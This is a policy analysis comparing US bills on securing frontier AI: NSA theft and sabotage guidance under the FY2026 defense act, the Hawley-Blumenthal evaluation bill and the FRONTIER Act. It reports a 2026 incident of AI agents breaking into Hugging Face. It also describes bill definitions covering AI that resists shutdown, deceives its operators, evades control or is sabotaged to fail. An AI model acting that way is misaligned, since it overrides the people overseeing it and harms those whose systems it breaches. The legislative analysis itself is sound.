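H.R. 3919 did not advance as a separate bill. FYI's tracker page, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), lists its introduction as the only action, although two more Democrats joined the original sponsors. The House Intelligence Committee instead put the playbook into its yearly intelligence authorization. Congress then enacted a much shorter version as section 6601 of the annual defense bill, Public Law 119-60, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025.

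The enacted text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025), directs the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft by hostile states. It mentions neither CBRN weapons nor model weights.

### The route through the intelligence bill

In September 2025 Coyle noted that LaHood, Gottheimer and Krishnamoorthi all sat on the House Intelligence Committee, which might give them enough influence to have the bill considered. The playbook instead advanced through the committee's own authorization bill. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chaired the committee, introduced that bill, H.R. 5167, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 8 September. The version the committee reported on 28 November includes the playbook as section 411.

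Section 411 copies most of H.R. 3919 word for word, including the weapons definition and the study of a government-secured AI project. The committee gave the NSA more time, moving the progress report from 90 to 180 days after enactment and the final report from 270 days to a year. It also added a clause telling the Director to consult other agencies as appropriate, naming the Bureau of Industry and Security, CAISI, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense. The list omits the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, but the Director could consult it too.

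The Senate had two relevant texts. Its Intelligence Committee had reported a separate authorization bill on 17 July, S. 2342, also called the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Section 607 of that bill is titled "Additional functions and requirements of Artificial Intelligence Security Center". On 19 November, Young and Kelly introduced the other text, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), as the counterpart to H.R. 3919.

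S. 3202 keeps the weapons definition but changes much of the rest. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and it extends the guidance to the AI supply chain, which includes training data, software frameworks and the machines that run a model. It drops the study of government involvement but recommends to everyone several measures that H.R. 3919 had listed only for the hypothetical government project, including protecting weights, vetting staff and controlling network access. It would also have the NSA prepare classified materials for briefing service providers, so that companies could learn some of what the agency knows about state hackers.

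The House and Senate intelligence committees then negotiated a joint text, which became Division F of the defense act. Section 6601 of that division adds the guidance to the functions of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, rather than creating a free-standing playbook. It does so by amending section 6504 of the previous year's intelligence authorization (Division F of Public Law 118-159). H.R. 3919 would have given the playbook to the same center. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) also has its own, unrelated section 6504, on chaplains at the CIA.

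### What changed and when

| | H.R. 3919 (11 June) | S. 3202 (19 November) | Section 411 (28 November) | Section 6601 (18 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI to protect | AI whose theft would be a grave threat, such as systems with expert CBRN ability | Same | Same | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | Same, with a focus on foreign actors | States and other highly resourced actors | Hostile states |
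| Sabotage | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Study of government involvement and a secure government project | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside experts | NSA must engage them | NSA must engage them | NSA must engage them | NSA may collaborate with them |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 and 365 days | 180 days and one year | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Required | Not required |

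S. 3202 was the first of the four texts to include sabotage and to leave out government involvement. The House committee's version, reported nine days later, makes neither change, so the final negotiators sided with the Senate on both.

All three bills include the weapons definition, the non-state attackers, the duty to engage outside experts and the dated reports, but the enacted text omits all four. The President signed the act 20 days after the House committee reported section 411, though the negotiators may have settled their wording earlier.

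The negotiators may also have started from a different text. Section 6601 gives an existing center more functions, as the heading of section 607 in the Senate's July bill describes. If they built on section 607, the weapons test may have disappeared because of that choice, without anyone specifically objecting to it.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the public explanation of the final text, gives no reason for the wording of section 6601. Its passages on AI concern how intelligence agencies choose and test the systems they use. The two committees also prepared a classified annex that, according to the statement, describes the "scope and intent" of their actions in detail. The House committee's report on H.R. 5167, from U.S. Congress (2025), also describes its annex as including explanatory language. If the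 negotiators recorded a reason, it may be in material the public cannot read.

The final vote also provides almost no evidence of members' views on the definition, because they were voting on a defense act with eight divisions, and the definition was a single provision in the sixth.

### Guidance for all advanced AI

Removing the weapons test from H.R. 3919 meant that the NSA Director no longer has to decide which capabilities would make a stolen model a grave threat, and can write one set of advice for every kind of advanced AI. The removal did not free any company from an obligation, because the bill imposed none on companies.

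This has some merit, since H.R. 3919 gave the NSA no power to demand the evidence such decisions require. Many defences are also the same whatever a model can do. A server that lets out data too slowly for anyone to copy the weights protects a coding assistant as well as a model with expert knowledge of viruses.

The broader scope is less helpful to a company deciding where to spend its money. The strictest measures in RAND's scheme, such as a completely isolated network, are expensive and slow down research, so no developer will apply them to everything it builds. Suppose a company has room on such a network for only one of two new models, one that is very good at software and one that matches trained virologists. H.R. 3919 would have directed the NSA to focus on models whose theft would do the most damage, so the agency's advice might have helped the company choose. Section 6601 allows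 the NSA to give that advice but does not require it.

The change also makes the guidance a weaker foundation for later regulation, a role Coyle had hoped the playbook might serve. A future Congress could require developers to follow the NSA's guidance, but it would need to define which models the requirement covers, because section 6601 does not separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

Section 6601, the enacted text, also uses the term "technology theft" without defining it, whereas H.R. 3919 defined it to include weights, architectures and "core algorithmic insights". Section 6601 does call for the NSA to identify anything in the supply chain, development or product lifecycle that would help a hostile state make progress on advanced AI. The NSA could hardly do that without discussing weights and training techniques, so the missing definition probably matters less than the loss of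 the weapons test.

### States and saboteurs

The "other highly resourced actors" in H.R. 3919 could include a large criminal group, but section 6601 covers only "nation-state adversaries". The difference matters little for technical defences, because a company that can keep out a foreign intelligence agency can also keep out most criminals.

The narrower wording fits the sponsors' arguments about China better than it fits the concern about weapons. A criminal gang that stole a model to sell it could supply the weights directly to less skilled people. Section 6601 does not require the NSA to consider such a gang unless the gang is working for a hostile government.

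It is also unclear whether section 6601 covers distillation. H.R. 3919 did, but section 6601 has no equivalent wording. Whether the Chinese firms in the September 2026 distillation warning count as a nation-state adversary may depend on how closely they work with their government.

Adding sabotage makes the guidance broader. A thief only needs to read the weights, while a saboteur needs to change something, such as the weights or the training data. A sabotaged model might fail at a chosen moment or give bad answers on one subject, and the developer could release it without noticing. Some defences against theft do little to prevent this. Limiting how fast data can leave a building does not stop an insider from altering a file inside it, so the developer also needs to control who can edit its files and check them for unauthorised changes.

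The difference shows in the enacted text's list of strategies, which comes from S. 3202: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST built its widely used Cybersecurity Framework around these five functions. H.R. 3919 had no equivalent of recovery. A developer has few ways to recover from theft because it cannot retrieve every copy of its weights, but after sabotage it can go back to a clean version if it kept one and can tell which version is clean.

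Sabotage has some connection with weapons, because a saboteur might weaken the safeguards on a model the public can use, which would then give dangerous help to people who never stole anything. But section 6601 does not mention safeguards, and the NSA may well concentrate on sabotage that would affect the armed forces or essential services.

### No due date

H.R. 3919 set deadlines for the NSA's reports, but section 6601 has no deadline and requires no report to Congress. If Congress had enacted the bill on the same day as section 6601, the NSA's progress report would have been due on 18 March 2026 and its final report, with a public version, on 14 September 2026. Under the slower schedule in section 411, the final report would have been due on 18 December 2026.

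The law requires the NSA to "publish" the guidance, but this means sharing it, at classified or unclassified levels, with the agencies, researchers and companies the Director considers appropriate. A classified document given to a few leading developers would apparently comply. The absence of a public document therefore does not show that the NSA has failed to do the work, and a developer the Director leaves out may never learn what the guidance recommends.

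This flexibility could make the guidance more useful to the companies that do receive it. Unlike H.R. 3919, section 6601 expressly allows the NSA to share classified guidance with private companies, although their staff would still need clearances. It also expressly lets the NSA update the guidance, which matters because AI guidance written in early 2026 could be out of date by the end of the year.

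The bigger harm is to oversight. The joint explanatory statement contains an example of what can happen when an agency neglects a duty. The previous year's intelligence authorization, which also contains the AI Security Center provision, required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later they had not done so. The committees complained that the intelligence agencies had not answered repeated questions about it, and gave them 30 days to establish the group and 60 days to brief Congress. The statement sets dates for several other reports as well, but none for the AI guidance.

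The enacted text also makes the NSA's work with outsiders optional. The earlier bills would have required the Director to consult developers and outside researchers, but now the NSA "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, researchers and companies. Companies could have refused to talk under H.R. 3919 as well, so the change mainly affects the NSA, which can now write the guidance without consulting anyone.

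Section 6601 also leaves out the exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act that H.R. 3919 and section 411 contained. The NSA can still speak with companies individually, but it may have to be more careful about privately asking a group of them for joint advice.

On the other hand, section 6601 lets the NSA provide computing resources to its collaborators, which none of the three earlier bills did. This could allow a university to test defences on models it could not otherwise afford to run. The collaboration may cover model "safety" as well as security, so the NSA could work with CAISI on what models can do, including whether they help with weapons. That would bring back some of the analysis that the weapons test required, but only if the NSA chose to do it.

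### Security as a condition of sale

Congress was more willing to set firm rules for the AI that the government itself uses. Section 6604, in the same title as the NSA guidance, bans DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. The joint explanatory statement adds that agencies should evaluate the training data and model weights of systems they are considering buying. The committees wanted agencies to know whether a system was fit and reliable before buying it, but such an evaluation does not protect the developer's copy from theft.

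Section 1513 comes closer to a security duty because it concerns security requirements for AI that the Defense Department buys. It is in Title XV, the act's title on cyberspace matters, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) outlines. Security terms in a defense contract bind the company that signs it. A company that breaks them can lose the contract, and one that lies about complying can face a fraud claim. Developers face no similar penalty for ignoring the NSA's guidance.

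The government can use its buying power to impose requirements on contractors that Congress did not impose on developers in general, but those requirements differ from the proposed security duties in three ways.

- **Consent.** A developer can avoid the terms by not selling to the department. For a company that wants military customers this is an expensive choice, but one that sells only to consumers and businesses gives up nothing.
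- **Trigger.** The obligation comes from the sale and has no necessary connection with weapons capability. A modest program for summarising documents could face security terms because an army office uses it, while a model with expert knowledge of pathogens faced none because its developer had no defence contract.
- **The protected copy.** Suppose a developer installs its model on a secure military network and also runs it on commercial servers for everyone else. If the contract covers only the military copy, a thief can take the same weights from the commercial servers. To prevent the theft, the terms would have to cover every place where the developer keeps the weights.

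Terms that broad would turn a purchase into something close to regulation of the whole company. Developers would probably resist them or charge more, and the department might hesitate to lose a leading supplier over servers it does not use. A developer could also build a separate military version of its model and apply the strict terms only to that version. But a company that has paid for a highly secure cluster may find it cheaper to keep its most valuable models there too, so the department's requirements could improve security for models it never buys.

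### The fiscal 2027 bills

Section 6601 amends an existing law, so Congress could add to it with another amendment. In a few lines, that amendment could insert the weapons definition from H.R. 3919 and set a deadline for the NSA's guidance. The obvious places for it are the next intelligence authorization and the next annual defense bill.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported S. 4615, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 20 May 2026. The committee's explanation of the bill, the *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026), followed on 5 August and includes additional and minority views. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026), an article in Executive Gov, reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved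 its own version in July and that the House bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models, for use in intelligence collection and cyber operations. That funding is for using AI rather than protecting it, though an agency that relies on a developer's model has more reason to care how well the developer protects it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defense bill, S. 4784, on 15 June. The reported text, *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has four divisions, none of which is an intelligence authorization. The fiscal 2026 act had eight, including the intelligence authorization that contains section 6601. If the negotiators follow the same course this time, the two intelligence committees will agree on a text and add it to the defense act near the end. An amendment to the NSA's guidance could then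 succeed or fail in closed negotiations like those that produced section 6601, and it would have to get through them before 3 January 2027.

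## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

On 29 September 2025, while the House Intelligence Committee was still working on the NSA playbook, two senators proposed a much stricter bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would bar companies from releasing very large AI models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Companies would have to give the department, on request, almost everything behind a model, including its weights. The bill has no provision on how the department should protect this material.

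Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsor the bill. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no further action. The page shows only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor.

### Weapons among the adverse incidents

The bill covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not depend on the model's purpose or on whether anyone in the United States can use it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a law.

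The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists five kinds, and also counts attempts to bring them about:

- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the AI departs from its instructions, exceeds its intended scope or resists shutdown
- a risk of "weaponization" by hostile foreign states, designated terrorist groups abroad or any other enemy of the US government
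- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets
- scheming, in which the AI deceives the people who designed or operate it

The bill never mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it doesn't define weaponization. Using a model to develop a pathogen would surely count, but so might using one to write malicious software or guide a drone. The bill also lists "weaponization potential" among the subjects for the department's report to Congress. The department would probably test for CBRN uplift, given what its laboratories do, but it could comply with the bill by concentrating on cyberattacks.

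The weaponization category also depends on who the user is. The bill defines foreign adversaries by a Commerce Department list that includes China and Russia, and terrorist organizations by the State Department's designations. An American with no foreign ties who wanted to make a nerve agent would be covered only as "another adversary", which is debatable. The question hardly matters for testing, because a model that can help a terrorist group can also help that American, but it would matter if Congress later reused the definition in a law that imposed duties.

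The list does not include model theft. An evaluator could reason that a foreign state might steal a poorly guarded model and weaponise it, and so treat weak security as part of the risk. But the programme would test models, and its listed activities do not include inspecting a developer's defences. The closest activity is developing recommended "containment protocols", which developers could ignore.

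### What a developer would have to do

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to participate and provide whatever materials the program needed. These could include a model's code, training data, weights and interface, along with details of its architecture and training.

Government testers would then try to get past the model's safeguards, using red teams with expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Some of the testing would be classified. The department would also arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

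A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, which means giving anyone outside the company access, whether by selling a service or publishing the weights. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas S. 5616 set $1 million a day as its maximum. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judges the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That depends on how far above the minimum a court would go, since a company with tens of billions in revenue could afford the minimum of $365 million for a full year. A small firm that substantially modified someone else's large model would face the same minimum.

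Under the bill, a developer has to comply with the programme, but its model doesn't have to pass a test. If the red team got accurate instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot, the company could still put it on sale the next day, provided it had supplied everything the department requested. The department could warn the company and Congress but, unlike the Commerce office in S. 5616, could not forbid the release. Some early descriptions made the bill sound stricter, like a permit system. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval", and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for operating without government clearance.

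The department might gain some power to delay a release because the bill doesn't define "participate". If the Secretary decided that participating included waiting for the tests to finish, companies would have to wait, and the bill sets no time limit on testing. Repeated requests for materials could also delay a release.

The ban on deployment has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. It would also cover models already on sale, since providing access counts as deployment. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for failing to join a programme that did not exist, but setting a start date in the bill would remove the doubt.

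MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own views, praises the bill but expresses regret that it does not require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The bill does give the Secretary some room to request materials at those stages, because its definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, and the duty to supply materials does not depend on any plan to release the model. But the Secretary would have to know about a run to request materials, and developers would not have to announce it.

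### The permanent plan and the 2023 licensing framework

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would recommend to Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. If the programme took its full 90 days to start, that would leave 270 days to recruit testers, examine models and write the plan. The plan would have to summarise the test results and, based on them, recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. It would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether the work needed a new office, a new agency or more money. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

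The department would also study whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization".

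The two senators had first favoured licensing. In September 2023, when Blumenthal chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology and Hawley was its senior Republican, they published a framework for a comprehensive AI law. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) reports that companies would have needed a government licence for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or for models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would have run the system and could have audited companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The framework would have let people harmed by AI sue. It also called for export controls and sanctions to keep AI technology from adversary nations, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil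 Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023).

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). S. 2938 came almost two years after that and is much narrower than the framework. It would still have the government examine powerful models before public release, but it drops the independent body, the lawsuits, the export controls and the coverage of facial recognition. The Secretary would only make recommendations about licensing. Romney and his colleagues had expected the same compute threshold to cover no model that existed in April 2024, so the bill also excludes GPT-4, the framework's own example.

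There is a good argument for the retreat from licensing. The senators' 2023 proposal would have had a regulator decide which models were safe enough to license before it had much experience testing them. Under S. 2938, the government would test models first and Congress would choose the rules afterwards. But a dangerous model could reach the public while Congress was still considering the plan.

### Why the Energy Department

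The bill gives no reason for choosing the Energy Department, but its requirement for classified tests suggests one. To find out whether a chatbot can help design a nuclear weapon, testers have to recognise a correct answer, and many of the correct answers are secret. The department oversees the laboratories that design American warheads, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. These laboratories have staff who are cleared to know the answers, buildings and networks where they can discuss them, and supercomputers that can run a large model in-house.

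They also have some experience testing AI. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a platform Livermore built with the department's cybersecurity office, where utilities and other energy organisations can upload models and attack them to find weaknesses. This experience is useful, but measuring whether a model leaks data differs from measuring whether it helps with weapons.

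The department is less suited to assessing the other risks the bill covers. Physicists and weapons engineers have no special knowledge of civil liberties or competition between companies. No agency could learn much about labour markets from a laboratory test, because a model's effect on jobs depends on how employers use it. Even on biological weapons, some of the expertise lies with health and defence agencies that the bill does not require the department to consult.

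In 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act in the House. It would have the department test advanced AI only for nuclear-related risks, a task closer to the department's strengths. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Like S. 2938, it would create a seven-year programme with annual reports to Congress. Its link to weapons is clearer than that of S. 2938, but it would not cover biological or chemical risks.

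### A second copy of the weights

Handing over a model's weights creates another copy for thieves to pursue. Suppose that, in a given year, they have a 5% chance of stealing a model from its developer and a 2% chance of stealing it from the department. If the two chances are independent, their chance of getting at least one copy is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.069, or 6.9%.

The second copy adds to the risk even though the department guards it better than the developer guards the first, because a thief can still try to steal the developer's copy. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

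The department would also hold models from several competing companies. If it stored them together, a foreign intelligence service could steal them all in one operation instead of having to break into each company separately. The service might also find the code, training data and technical details there, which would help it build the next model.

S. 2938 has almost no provisions for securing the model weights the department would hold. Its opening, non-binding statement of Congress's views calls for a "secure" testing programme. The operative sections require classified testing, which would bring security clearances and protected networks for at least some of the work. But they don't require the department to keep the weights on those networks, limit who can open the files, tell a developer about a break-in or delete a copy when testing ends. They also don't specify what happens to the copies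 when the programme expires after seven years. The third-party assessments could also give people outside the government access to the weights.

Patrick Coyle pointed out in his October 2025 commentary that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing what companies submit, either on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Release of model weights under that act is unlikely, because it exempts trade secrets and classified information. Sharing within the government is a more realistic concern, because each agency that received a copy would be another place to steal it from, and an intelligence agency might want a model without safeguards for its own operations.

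The department has good reasons to want the weights anyway. Testers cannot type classified questions about warheads into a chatbot on a company's ordinary servers, so they need either a copy of the model inside a classified facility or a developer willing to build such a facility. With the weights, they can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and measure what a thief could do with it. Testers with only the public version would mostly learn how well the safeguards work.

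The bill allows less risky arrangements, since it requires developers to supply only materials "necessary" for the programme. For many biology and cybersecurity tests, government staff could work on a version without safeguards at the developer's site, without moving the weights. For classified tests, a laboratory could load the weights onto an isolated machine and erase them afterwards. The Secretary could adopt such rules without changing the bill, but a future Secretary could abandon them, so the drafters would do better to put them in the text. KDXU reports that the ATOMIC Act calls for developers to provide "secure access" and includes protections for trade secrets, so its sponsors seem to have given the problem more thought.

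S. 2938 would not make the developer's own copy of the weights any safer. It has no equivalent of the standards that CISA would have written under S. 5616, so a company could comply fully while keeping its weights on a poorly defended server. The permanent plan might recommend a security requirement, but it does not have to cover theft.

### Regulation by another name

Coyle's main objection was that the bill amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme". It requires developers to hand over information and penalises those that refuse. Although it doesn't give the department authority to oversee developers, he was certain that these requirements would turn into active regulation. He also noted that the bill provides no new funding.

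Coyle is right that the duties are real, and the bill requires the department to recommend further regulation. But the department could not impose those recommendations, so Congress would have to pass another law. Its failure to act on earlier proposals makes Coyle's certainty hard to share. The lack of money might be the bigger constraint, because a programme with too few testers would collect sensitive files faster than the testers could learn from them.

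In his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley defended the bill as "common-sense testing and oversight" that would keep Congress and the public better informed about risks. Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. In a summary given to Axios for *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the sponsors contrasted their bill with proposals that would take a "hands-off approach". The bill would regulate companies because, in the sponsors' view, somebody other than the companies should be checking their products.

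The bill's breadth is also deliberate. Hawley said that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and Blumenthal named infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties as what a federal evaluator should watch. Neither mentioned biological or nuclear weapons in those statements. Romney and his colleagues had kept to a few catastrophic risks partly because other laws and proposals dealt with the rest. The broader scope may attract members who care more about jobs than about pathogens, but it also gives opponents more to object to and spreads an unfunded programme across subjects its testers don't know.

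Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, considers testing before release important but insufficient, and wants developers to report harmful events afterwards. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident at length but doesn't require anyone to report one.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. The break-in gave the bill's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, a stronger example of why company testing might not be enough. That September, a year after introducing the bill, they asked congressional leaders for a vote in a letter that cited recent incidents of agents hacking into websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote, as quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The incidents support their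 case for outside testing of what agents can do. They are weaker support for collecting weights, because the government can require a developer to report a break-in without having a copy of its model.

On 7 October 2026 Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee that has the bill, proposed an alternative to the Energy Department's role. Under her framework, NIST would write safety standards for AI capable of catastrophic harm, including chemical and biological threats. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that independent auditors would verify compliance before a developer could release a covered model. This goes further than S. 2938, which requires developers to submit to testing but sets no standard for them to meet.

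Hawley has meanwhile put more emphasis on liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a hearing on 30 September 2026 he called for companies to pay for damage caused by AI agents they design recklessly. Liability would give companies a reason to take care without requiring a government office to hold their model weights. It would work less well if someone used a stolen model to help make a weapon, because victims would have to trace the weapon to the model and the model to its developer, and a large enough attack could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

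## The FRONTIER Act of 2026

The FRONTIER Act would require larger developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a plan for protecting their model weights. Any developer of a frontier model would also have to report a theft of its weights to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers would keep their weights, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the government collect them.

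On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which its sponsors released on 4 June. The draft also covered jobs, education and research. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft up by subject because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

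The FRONTIER Act leaves out some of the draft's security provisions, including a report, listed in the draft's table of contents, on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software. The draft would have made CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, responsible for oversight and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill gives that responsibility to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but authorises no money for it, apart from fees to pay for a register of developers.

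### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to serious harm. That means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

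- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The June draft had the same casualty and damage figures, but its weapons provision did not mention cyber weapons. It also did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose a thief sells a stolen model to three groups, and each uses it to make a chemical weapon that kills 20 people. The 60 deaths could count together under the draft but not under the bill. The single-incident requirement may matter little in practice, because a model that can help with three such attacks probably also creates a foreseeable risk of a larger one.

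The word "storage" is also new. It is useful for preventing theft because it makes clear that a developer can create a catastrophic risk by keeping a dangerous model where someone could steal it, even if the developer never releases it.

The bill excludes risks from information that people can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A company therefore could not use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. But the weapons provision covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a company might argue that a free open model makes the help public. The bill does not settle whether help from such a model counts as publicly available.

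### Which developers the bill covers

The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This covers models that a company uses only internally, while S. 5616 is unclear on whether it covers them. But the FRONTIER Act's definition leaves out specialised biology models, however much compute their developers use.

The bill divides developers into three tiers. Each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

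| Tier | Threshold | Main duty concerning weight theft | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Report unauthorised access to weights | The Under Secretary reviews reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a plan that covers weight security | An independent auditor, every year |
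| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Undergo assessment of whether its protections are adequate | A licensed verification organisation, at least every six months |

A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a research model but earned only $20 million would have to report a theft but would not need a security plan, even though its weights could be as dangerous as those of a company with many customers. The June draft would have exempted this laboratory because it covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year.

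The July bill is weaker than the draft in another respect. The draft would have required any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to get an outside assessment of whether its protections were adequate. Under the bill, a company with $3 billion in revenue and $6 billion in spending over three years would only need an auditor to check that it had followed its own plan.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. When setting the compute threshold, the Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. If developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, as MIRI estimated, those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

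### Security through the developer's own plan

Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework would explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

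That wording covers sabotage as well as theft and still lets developers publish their weights. Each company would decide most of what its security duty involves, but it could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation if it broke its own plan.

The company could redact the published plan to protect its cybersecurity, but it would have to explain the redaction and send the Under Secretary the full text. Allowing redaction is sensible because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief, but it also means that outsiders could not easily tell a strong security plan from a weak one.

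A developer would have to review its plan every year. It could also change the plan, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. If a security measure proved too expensive, the developer could therefore drop it first and explain afterwards, as long as the plan still met federal minimum requirements.

The duty to protect weights applies to all of a large developer's nonpublic frontier models, whether or not they can help with weapons. The plan must include thresholds for identifying models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the bill does not require stronger security for models that cross them. A developer could choose to commit to stronger security for those models, for instance by promising to keep any model with expert knowledge of viruses on an isolated network.

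### Who decides whether the protection is good enough

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for the plans, including their provisions on weight security. The bill does not specify how demanding the requirements should be. They could require every large developer to protect its weights from criminal syndicates, which is roughly RAND's SL3, or merely list topics for a plan to cover. Trahan's office calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow" in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which suggests that the sponsors did not expect a detailed technical code.

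Each year, an auditor would check whether a large developer had substantially complied with its plan, but would not assess whether the plan was adequate. If a developer promised weak protection and provided it, the auditor would have no deviation to report. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, though neither could have a financial interest in the other and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would need experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the bill does not require expertise in computer security, which is mostly what an audit of weight protection calls for.

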